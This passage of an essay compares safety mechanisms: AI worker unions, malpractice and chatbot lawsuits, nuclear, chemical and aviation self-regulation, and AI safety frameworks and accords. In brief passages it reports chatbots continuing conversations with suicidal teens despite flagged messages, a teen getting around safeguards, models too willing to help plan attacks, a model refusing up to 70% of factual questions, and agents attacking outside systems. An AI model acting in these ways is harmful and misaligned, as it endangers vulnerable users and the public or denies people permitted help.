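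Employees told Nolan that they had lost influence because of layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI. A company also has more to lose by refusing Pentagon work when its rivals accept it. OpenAI, xAI and others signed similar agreements with the Pentagon. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. DeepMind's researchers may be in a stronger position than most Google staff. Those who spoke to Steinhorn said that they are hard to replace and that the company has not had layoffs in years. They also want to organise soon, before companies can claim that AI can do their jobs.

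In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, had declined to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Within about a week of the story, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

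These concessions have mostly concerned speech, which is easier for a company to grant than the loss of a large customer. They may still matter for safety, because a former employee can give critics the kind of clue that helped the honest party in Block and colleagues' experiment. California's SB 53 already protects certain AI employees who report catastrophic risks, and British law overrides contracts that forbid certain kinds of whistleblowing. But a researcher who merely thinks a safety test was weak may not know whether these laws protect her, so a lifetime ban on criticism could still keep her quiet.

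### How far AI staff resemble miners

A miner who argues for a stronger roof is protecting himself, and a miners' union represents nearly everyone the roof could fall on. The 1,200 people in DeepMind's London office are a tiny fraction of those a dangerous model could harm. AI researchers have a personal reason to prevent a catastrophe, since it might kill them too, but nearly all the benefit of preventing it would go to people outside the union.

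Treating toxic waste protects a factory's neighbours but puts the workers who handle it at extra risk. Schauf and Schoonjans (2022), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, used close union elections at American facilities to see which interest prevailed. After unionising, facilities handled less of their waste on site, whether by recycling it, treating it or burning it for energy. The neighbours weren't necessarily worse off, because a factory can also produce less waste in the first place. But we would expect less handling if unions put their members first.

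AI employees may also profit from taking risks, because many own shares in their company. A researcher with shares worth $2 million would lose $100,000 if a delayed launch cut their value by 5%. This incentive is probably weaker at DeepMind, whose parent company has many other businesses, than at a company that sells only AI. Shares may also make people less inclined to organise. Steinhorn gives stock options and high pay as reasons why unions are rare in technology. About 3.7% of American computer and mathematical workers belong to a union, compared with about 10% of other workers.

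Organised employees can oppose a check on their company, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. OpenAI's board, which had formal power over the company, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within days. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Money may not have been their main reason, since they may also have trusted Altman or feared that the company would collapse.

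AI staff don't always act out of self-interest, though. People at DeepMind are organising largely because of harm to strangers in Gaza, and Liguori gave up her job over it. But concern about their own jobs may attract more people. In July 2026, union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections signed by 4,500 Google workers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). About seven times as many people signed it as signed the letter about the Pentagon, although the two campaigns may have reached different numbers of people.

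A union could also change its priorities. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American AI workers worry more about threats to humanity's existence than about military contracts, and that this might lead them to form their own unions. Such a union would have more reason to bargain over testing and release. But it would have to keep the members who care most about safety, who may be the first to resign. When Liguori left, she became freer to criticise Google but lost her vote in the union election.

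The reported demands at DeepMind also leave out the miners' strongest power, which is that their committee can stop work for everyone by closing a dangerous section. If one researcher refuses to work on a project, the company can give the work to somebody else. The equivalent of the miners' committee at an AI company would be an elected committee that could see safety test results, accompany outside evaluators and delay a release until someone had dealt with a serious fault. British law would not force Google to negotiate over such a committee, so staff would have to persuade the company to accept one, perhaps by threatening to strike.

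## Lawsuits and liability as a means to safety

People who believe that an AI product has injured them can sue its maker without anyone's agreement, whereas DeepMind's staff would need Google's agreement to negotiate over how it tests its models. A company that is sued has to answer in court and pay damages if it loses. This risk, known as liability, is supposed to make companies more careful. Lawsuits are a clear case of structured opposition, and there are decades of evidence from American medicine on whether they make people safer.

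### Adversarial legalism

Robert Kagan, the political scientist who wrote *Going by the Book* with Eugene Bardach, calls the American habit of governing through lawsuits "adversarial legalism". *American Adversarialism*, a review essay, quotes his definition of it as "policymaking, policy implementation, and dispute resolution by means of lawyer-dominated litigation". Suppose a factory pollutes a river. In much of Europe, an agency would set a limit and officials would enforce it. In the United States, the factory may challenge the limit in court, an environmental group may sue the agency for setting it too high, and people downstream may sue the factory.

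In *Regulation in a Litigious State*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kagan explains that many American laws let private citizens enforce them because Americans distrust government and suspect that regulators won't. Outsiders can therefore act when officials are idle or captured by the industries they regulate, and courts can respond to injustices that politicians have ignored.

A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose information through discovery, a process in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. In Block and colleagues' experiment, opposition worked badly when only the guilty party knew the damaging fact, and discovery can uncover such facts. But it usually starts only after a judge has let the case go ahead, so the person suing needs some evidence to begin with.

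When asked what role litigation should play in regulation, Kagan answered, "As little as possible." He calls it costly, very slow and often infuriating. The threat of a suit makes officials focus more on a law's purpose, but also makes them more rigid. The Niskanen Center cites other scholars who object that litigation reduces complex social problems to disputes between two parties. Kagan still considers litigation essential against a company that breaks the rules persistently or seriously, which is much the same role Scholz gave to retaliation.

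### Does the threat of a lawsuit improve medical care?

American patients can sue doctors and hospitals for malpractice, meaning negligent care that injures them. The risk of a suit varies between states and over time, partly because some states have capped damages or made claims harder to bring. Researchers can therefore check whether care is better where the risk is higher.

In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed 37 studies published since 1990. The table shows how many found any link between liability risk and quality of care. Studies that looked at several outcomes may appear in more than one row.

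| Outcome | Studies | No link found | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety indicators | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Even the positive results were mostly weak. The reviewers describe the evidence in the first two rows as limited, and the links in the last row appeared only in some analyses. They conclude that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

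Doctors might still be less careful if nobody could sue them. Nearly all the studies compare more liability with less. Sage and Underhill (2020) point out in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial on the review, that there is very little research on places with no liability. They also note that 21 of the 37 studies measured liability risk using figures such as the number of claims or the price of insurance. These rise when doctors make more mistakes, so the data could hide a real benefit from liability. Studies of changes in the law mostly avoid this problem, but doctors often don't know that the law has changed.

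The standard that the law sets may matter more than how much liability it imposes. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena studied states that changed the legal standard for judging doctors, and found signs that treatment improved where the new standard was higher. In a 2014 version of the paper, they also looked at reforms such as caps on damages, and estimated that liability played "at most a modest role". For AI, this suggests that lawsuits will do more good where the standard of care is clear, such as a test that every developer should run, than where each jury has to decide what was reasonable.

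### Why the incentive is weak

Few injured patients file a claim. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* cites research showing that real injuries are common but few lead to payment. Suppose a negligent mistake does $500,000 of harm, and one such mistake in twenty leads to full compensation. The average mistake then costs the doctor's side $25,000. A precaution that costs $100,000 for each mistake it prevents would be well worth it for patients, but would lose the doctor money.

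Insurance weakens the incentive further. The insurer pays the $25,000, and unless it charges careless doctors more, a careful doctor saves nothing.

Malpractice claims also match actual negligence poorly. Many patients win payment for injuries that weren't the doctor's fault, and some sue only to find out whether anyone was negligent. A doctor who thinks lawsuits are random has little reason to change how she works. Sage and Underhill add that doctors base their beliefs about lawsuits more on rumour and anecdote than on evidence. *Defensive Medicine*, a review article, reports that in the five states with the highest malpractice risk, 68% of doctors said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering needless tests to protect themselves in court. In the five states with the lowest risk, 64% did.

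Even a strong incentive can't prevent every error. Doctors already want their patients to live, and they still make mistakes. Sage and Underhill argue that most serious errors come from the way hospitals organise care, and that fear of blame makes doctors less open about what went wrong. They would rather hold the hospital responsible than the individual doctor.

AI companies are more like the hospital in this respect. A company that loses a lawsuit can change its product for every user at once, and it may pay a large part of the damages itself. Liability could therefore influence AI companies more than it has influenced doctors. But it can't make a company fix faults that the company doesn't know about.

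### What anaesthetists learned from old claims

Lawsuits can also improve safety through the records they produce. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patients' injuries, and their premiums soared. As Cheney (1999) recounts in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*, the profession's national society decided to lower premiums by preventing injuries. Serious accidents under anaesthesia are so rare that even a large hospital sees few, but insurers had files on hundreds, each with medical records, expert opinions and summaries of sworn testimony.

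Volunteer anaesthetists went to the insurers' offices and summarised the files of closed claims without recording any names. Among the first 900 claims, they found 14 young, healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. Six died and the other eight suffered brain damage, although their doctors had followed the accepted procedure. The researchers suspected that the usual resuscitation didn't get enough blood to these patients' brains, and recommended giving adrenaline early.

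The files also showed that breathing problems caused a large share of the deaths and brain injuries. Sometimes the patient got too little air, and sometimes the doctor had put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe. The society took these findings into account when it wrote standards that required monitors for oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath. The share of claims involving death or brain damage fell from 56% in the 1970s to 31% in the early 1990s.

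Cheney, who directed the project, cautions that the percentages would also fall if more people claimed for minor injuries, and that the files don't show how many operations went well. The standards might also have appeared without the project. But premiums dropped considerably, which suggests fewer severe injuries. As we would expect if the monitors worked, claims over breathing tubes placed in the gullet and patients getting too little air became rarer, while claims over tubes that were hard to insert, which monitors wouldn't prevent, stayed about as common.

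The standards came from both opposition and cooperation. Patients' claims produced the files and the financial pressure, and the doctors' own society used the files to develop standards, with insurers' consent and a promise of anonymity. AI companies could do something similar if insurers or courts passed anonymised claims to a safety body. But a claim took about five years to close and reach the database, and by then an AI company would have replaced the model several times.

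### Michigan's disclosure programme

The University of Michigan Health System tried a more cooperative approach in July 2001. When a patient complained or staff reported an injury, the hospital investigated. If it found a medical error, it admitted the error and offered compensation. If it found none, it explained why and defended itself in court if necessary. By February 2003 it had linked these investigations to its work on patient safety.

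In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues compared the years before the programme with those after it.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
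| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |

Many hospitals had feared that admitting errors would invite more lawsuits, but the Michigan health system had 65% fewer. The rate of new claims had been stable before 2001 and then began to fall, which makes it more likely that the programme helped. But the study had no comparison group, claims were falling across the state in those years, and the state had restricted malpractice suits in 1994. Some of the researchers also worked for the health system. Other hospitals might not get the same results, because the system had its own insurance company and employed nearly all its doctors.

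The study also counted claims rather than injuries. The share of claims that led to compensation fell from 50.5% to 42.8%. Fewer patients may have been hurt, or some may have accepted an explanation when a lawyer could have won them compensation. Incident reports from staff rose from 2,660 in the financial year 2001 to 15,650 in 2008. This probably reflects more openness, since harm is unlikely to have risen sixfold while claims fell. But reports had started to rise before the programme began.

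Michigan's patients kept their right to sue, so the programme wasn't pure self-regulation. As in Scholz's model, the hospital cooperated with people who could retaliate. An AI company could copy the programme by telling users when its product may have harmed them and offering compensation, but it would have less reason to do so if those users couldn't sue.

### Families who sue chatbot companies

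In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, the startup behind the Character.AI chatbots. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long, intimate conversations with the chatbots. She argued that the product was defective and its makers negligent. She also sued Google and the startup's two founders, whom Google had rehired weeks earlier in a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

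In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI agreed to settle her case and four others in January 2026, as Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports. Without a trial, no court publicly heard evidence from inside the company.

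Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI rushed safety testing of its GPT-4o model, and that its software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but no safeguard ended the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that Adam had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

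In both cases, the most detailed evidence in the original complaints came from the sons' saved conversations rather than company files. Internal records have since started to emerge through a state lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI draws on the company's own records, and a group of state attorneys general cited that complaint in October 2026.

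Both companies changed their products after the suits. Character.AI added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources, and in October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its bots. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls about a month later.

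The companies also faced pressure besides the lawsuits. Senators began questioning Character.AI about safety in April 2025, and that September the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered both companies to hand over information about their chatbots' effects on children. California passed a law on companion chatbots about two weeks before Character.AI announced its restrictions. Character.AI had also hired a new chief executive, partly to improve its reputation on safety. The evidence that a lawsuit had a direct effect is stronger for OpenAI because it acted so soon after being sued, although it may already have been working on the controls.

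The suits may also have worked indirectly, since a lawsuit can influence regulators without reaching a verdict. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before the Senate in September 2025, and their cases brought the issue to public attention.

It isn't clear whether these changes have saved lives. A teenager whom Character.AI turns away can talk to another chatbot. Families have continued to sue OpenAI, including a Canadian mother whose case The Straits Times reported in *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another family alleges that ChatGPT planned how their daughter should reduce the drug that controlled her epilepsy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. New suits don't show that the safeguards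 failed, since some may concern conversations from before the changes, and publicity encourages other families to come forward.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It had more than $50 million in debt, and the auction of its assets was due to start from a $20 million bid by Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Anyone with an unpaid claim against the company may now have to compete with its other creditors. The attorneys general have told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy, so the bankruptcy has at least given critics another place to press their demands.

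### Harm too large to compensate

Lawsuits usually begin after someone has been hurt. A judge can order a company to stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone, but normally only if the person suing can show that a specific injury is likely. Almost everyone shares the risk of an AI catastrophe, and nobody has an injury to sue over until it happens.

It may be hard to prove who caused a harm. The Raines had a record of what ChatGPT told their son. But if a terrorist used several AI models to help design a virus, the victims would have no such record, and each developer could blame the others.

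A company also can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion plans to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. If a $20 billion precaution would remove the risk, it would be worth the cost to society, but a developer that cared only about money would refuse. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insured, and after a large enough disaster there might be no court left to order payment or insurer left to make it.

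As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster. The damages would reflect the larger risk, so companies would pay for it before a catastrophe, while they still had the money. A court would need evidence of how close the accident came to something worse. Much of that evidence would come from the company's own safety research, so the threat of extra damages might also discourage companies from doing such research.

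## Industry self-regulation and cooperation with regulators

If the threat of damages discourages companies from looking for faults, cooperation may uncover more of them. The best example is American nuclear power, where the companies inspect one another. The chemical industry tried something similar with weaker rules and did much worse.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors feared that a second accident anywhere could destroy the industry. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Rees wrote the first in-depth account of what followed, *Hostages of Each Other*, and judged it a surprising success for self-regulation.

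INPO's inspectors, many of them on loan from other plants, spend about two weeks watching a plant's staff at work, then give the plant a confidential grade. The chief executives learn how their plants compare at a yearly meeting, which puts pressure on them to avoid ranking last. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists this pressure among the reasons INPO works, along with blunt reports, the effect on insurance rates, and independence from both its members and the regulator. Because the grades are secret, staff can admit mistakes without publicity, though their chief executive still has to answer for them.

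In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong. By the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. The improvement can't all be attributed to INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and every shutdown costs the owner money. Every operator joined INPO, so we can't compare members with non-members.

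INPO also had a powerful regulator behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects plants and can fine their owners. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, found that INPO had no legal authority over them. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. While the plant was idle and losing money, INPO sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the chief executive retired within months. This is close to what Scholz's model recommends, which is friendly treatment for companies that cooperate, backed by a real threat if they stop.

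Insurance strengthened the operators' common interest. A federal law made them pay for one another's accidents, and the commentator Jack Devanney argues that this is why they founded INPO. The fear of closure was probably a stronger motive, because in 1979 the law capped each operator's share at $5 million per reactor. Devanney also points out that a plant outside INPO would struggle to get insurance, so operators have little real choice about joining.

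Peer inspectors and regulators can both miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of an American football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. INPO's peer inspectors had not caught the damage, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog, later opposed a plan to replace some of the NRC's engineering inspections with the plants' own assessments. It argued that the NRC's inspections find hidden weaknesses that other checks seldom reveal.

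### Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Except near the plants, people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership.

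Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, asked companies to adopt more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose the amount, and using less office paper could count. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and nobody had to check the grade. A board member of the trade association that ran the program called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

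King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and judged each plant against others of similar size in the same industry. Members tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with, and after the programme started they cleaned up more slowly than non-members.

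King and Lenox had considered whether a scheme could work without penalties if companies shamed each other, came to share higher standards, or passed on useful methods. The industry's thousands of meetings gave companies plenty of chances to do all three. But membership also provided what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", because a dirty company that joined looked much like a clean one. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

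That conclusion goes a little beyond the data. No member faced real sanctions, so the study can't show what sanctions would have done, and the nuclear power industry differs from the chemical industry in many other ways. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members' progress is stronger than the evidence for why.

The industry later replaced the codes and required outside verification of a new security programme, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care, according to a federal report he cites in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. They could do that research only because the law required plants to publish their emissions. No law requires AI developers to publish comparable figures on how often their models do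 something dangerous.

### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

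The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report near misses, but many hesitated to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 they have sent their reports to the space agency NASA instead, which removes the names before sharing anything. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually avoids a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Many airlines now also run their own reporting schemes, in which the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union review each report together. These schemes are cooperative, but they also resemble the tripartism that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, because the union usually takes part in the reviews.

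In the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed a joint team to study accidents and agree on remedies. Its goal was to cut the risk of death on American airliners by 80% in ten years, and it reported a fall of 83%. Aircraft were improving anyway, and the FAA made some of the remedies compulsory, such as equipment that warns pilots of high ground ahead. The team's record is still evidence against the view that regulators must avoid working closely with industry.

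### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA also lets manufacturers' engineers do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. It once appointed these engineers itself and dealt with them directly. In 2009 Boeing joined a newer system, under which the company chose the engineers and they reported to its managers.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, wrong sensor readings made the software push the nose down repeatedly, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about when the software could operate. As a result, the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn allowed Boeing to leave the software out of the manuals.

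A congressional committee published an internal survey from 2016 in which 39% of the Boeing staff who worked on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the new model required its pilots to train in a simulator. Telling the FAA everything about the software could have triggered that discount. But a pilot who reports a near miss gains protection and does the airline little harm. Cooperation seems to produce honest information when honesty carries little risk, and to fail when it threatens a major product.

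The FAA had delegated certification work to manufacturers for decades while flying became safer, so delegation alone doesn't explain the 737 MAX crashes. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in which employees do the work, and banned managers from interfering with them. An evaluator inside an AI company would need similar protection when reporting a problem could delay a launch.

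### Do friendly regulators get better results?

Earnhart and Glicksman (2015), in *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement*, tried to measure the effect of cooperation directly. They surveyed American chemical plants whose wastewater the government regulated between 1999 and 2001, and asked about seven features of each plant's relationship with its regulator.

| Feature | Counted as cooperative | Counted as coercive |
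|---|---|---|
| General relationship | Cooperative | Coercive |
| Treatment by the regulator | Always fair | Sometimes or always unfair |
| Officials the plant deals with | Usually the same one | Several |
| Asked the official's supervisor to settle a dispute | No | Yes |
| Asked a politician for help | No | Yes |
| Agency | State | Federal |
| Would admit an inspector who arrived unannounced | Yes | No |

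Earnhart and Glicksman then compared these answers with how often each plant audited its own compliance with the wastewater rules, which was their measure of environmental management. After adjusting for other influences, they found that plants with more cooperative relationships audited more often. Audits are an intermediate outcome, but they cite earlier work in which plants that audited more often also kept within their pollution limits better.

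Causation could also run the other way, since regulators may be friendlier to plants that already take pollution seriously, and such plants have less to fear from a surprise visit. Some of the features also have drawbacks. Seeing the same official every time, for example, was one of the conditions under which Braithwaite and Grabosky found agencies going easy on companies. In a companion paper, Earnhart and Glicksman found that plants with stable relationships with the regulator audited themselves more often, but that plants which felt the regulator always treated them fairly did so less often, perhaps because they saw less need to protect themselves.

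Older studies that Earnhart and Glicksman review tend to find coercion more effective than cooperation. Harrison found in 1995 that Canadian paper mills, whose regulators preferred cooperation, obeyed water pollution rules much less often than American mills. Burby found that most of the American states that controlled soil erosion best were highly coercive. These studies compare whole countries or states, which differ in many ways besides enforcement style.

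The two sets of results may be compatible. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) interviewed managers at chemical and electroplating plants for *Motivating Management*. Few managers had changed their behaviour because of a particular fine, whether against their own company or another. Years of steady inspection and enforcement had influenced them far more. A friendly official may get good results partly because managers know that regulators can penalise them.

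### AI companies' rules for themselves

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 16 companies promised to write their own at a summit in Seoul the next year. Like the Responsible Care codes, these frameworks let each company choose its own targets, and a company can also revise them. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a breach can have legal consequences. Watchdogs have already alleged some breaches.

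The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is closer to the chemical industry's association than to the nuclear industry's INPO. It doesn't inspect or grade its members, and it lets each company decide on outside assessment. But its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, which is the closest AI equivalent of aviation's safety reports.

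In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with dangerous requests, such as planning attacks. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

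OpenAI and Anthropic's testing of each other's models was a promising experiment, because a rival has both the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look. But each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. Either company could also have ended the exchange whenever it liked. Around the time of the exchange, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models over an alleged breach of its terms, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

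In September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks that it asks of companies:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave.
2. A separate internal team that checks whether those controls work.
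3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

On paper, this is more demanding than Responsible Care was in its first decade because it includes an outside check. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it only "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. A company that skips the third layer would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, as a lagging chemical company did.

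### Anthropic delays a model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and to better secure the model's weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and other projects.

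This looks like self-regulation at its best, since Anthropic accepted a real disadvantage that no law required. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how outsiders could tell a meaningful pause from a convenient gap between training runs. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) responds to this kind of doubt by proposing that evaluators with employee-like access verify such commitments.

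The delay may do little to slow AI down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the run that starts in January can presumably use better methods than one started in November.

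Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on the next ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the company kept doing this as AI took over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

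These forecasts leave out the other purpose of the delay, which is work on alignment and security. If 100 people spend six weeks on it, they will do more than 11 years of one person's work. That could make the next model safer even if the model arrives at almost the same time, though nobody outside the company can yet say whether it will.

### Does AI have what made self-regulation work?

Nuclear operators believed that one accident could ruin them all. Amodei makes a similar appeal when he urges every frontier company to act as if OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked outside systems, had happened to it. Investors don't seem to expect shared ruin. In the same month, Basu reports, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. A shared reputation may not be enough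 either, because chemical companies had a bad one after Bhopal, and joining Responsible Care didn't make them clean up any faster. Nuclear operators also founded INPO after Three Mile Island, an accident their industry survived, whereas the first AI accident that frightens every company could be much worse.

When the nuclear industry founded INPO in 1979, most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so a plant in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in California. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a company that shares a technique for making models follow instructions more reliably also helps its competitors improve their products. INPO kept working after many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, so competition need not end an existing scheme, though it may well prevent a new one from starting. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386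 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Competition law is another obstacle. King and Lenox note that it often limits how far an industry can punish members who break a joint agreement, and Amodei writes that companies would need the government's support for some kinds of coordination on the pace of AI. Peer inspection would also be harder than in nuclear power, where INPO could borrow inspectors from dozens of plants that didn't compete with the one they visited, because almost anyone qualified to inspect a frontier developer works for a rival or might want to work for one.

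The small number of companies does have one advantage, since theories of collective action predict that one member of a small group may care enough about the common good to contribute more than its share. King and Lenox give the example of DuPont, which was so large that improving the whole industry's reputation was worthwhile even if others did nothing. Anthropic's delay may be another example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes a way to spread good practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then take more interest. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects that some applicants praise a practice mainly to get the job. He also objects that a company that leads on safety by building the most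 capable models pushes its rivals to build faster too.

The largest gap is the lack of a regulator like the NRC, which already had the power to shut down any reactor in the country when the nuclear companies founded INPO. No American law requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, so an AI version of INPO that lost patience with a member could not ask a regulator to stop that member's work. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block both the training and the release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects bitter arguments over which risks are unacceptable, but he supports the proposal because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

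## Public exposure of faults by outsiders

Even where no regulator can stop a company's work, anyone who finds a fault in its product can publish it. The company then has to fix the fault or explain to its customers why it hasn't. Computer security researchers have worked this way for decades and developed rules meant to press companies for fixes without giving criminals too much help. Economists and computer scientists have also measured how publicity affected workplace safety in the United States and the accuracy of facial-analysis software.

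### Private notice, then a deadline

A vulnerability is a fault in software that an attacker can use, for instance to read someone's messages. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds one privately tells the vendor (the company or project that makes the software), allows time for a fix and then publishes the details. The main dispute is over who sets the publication date.

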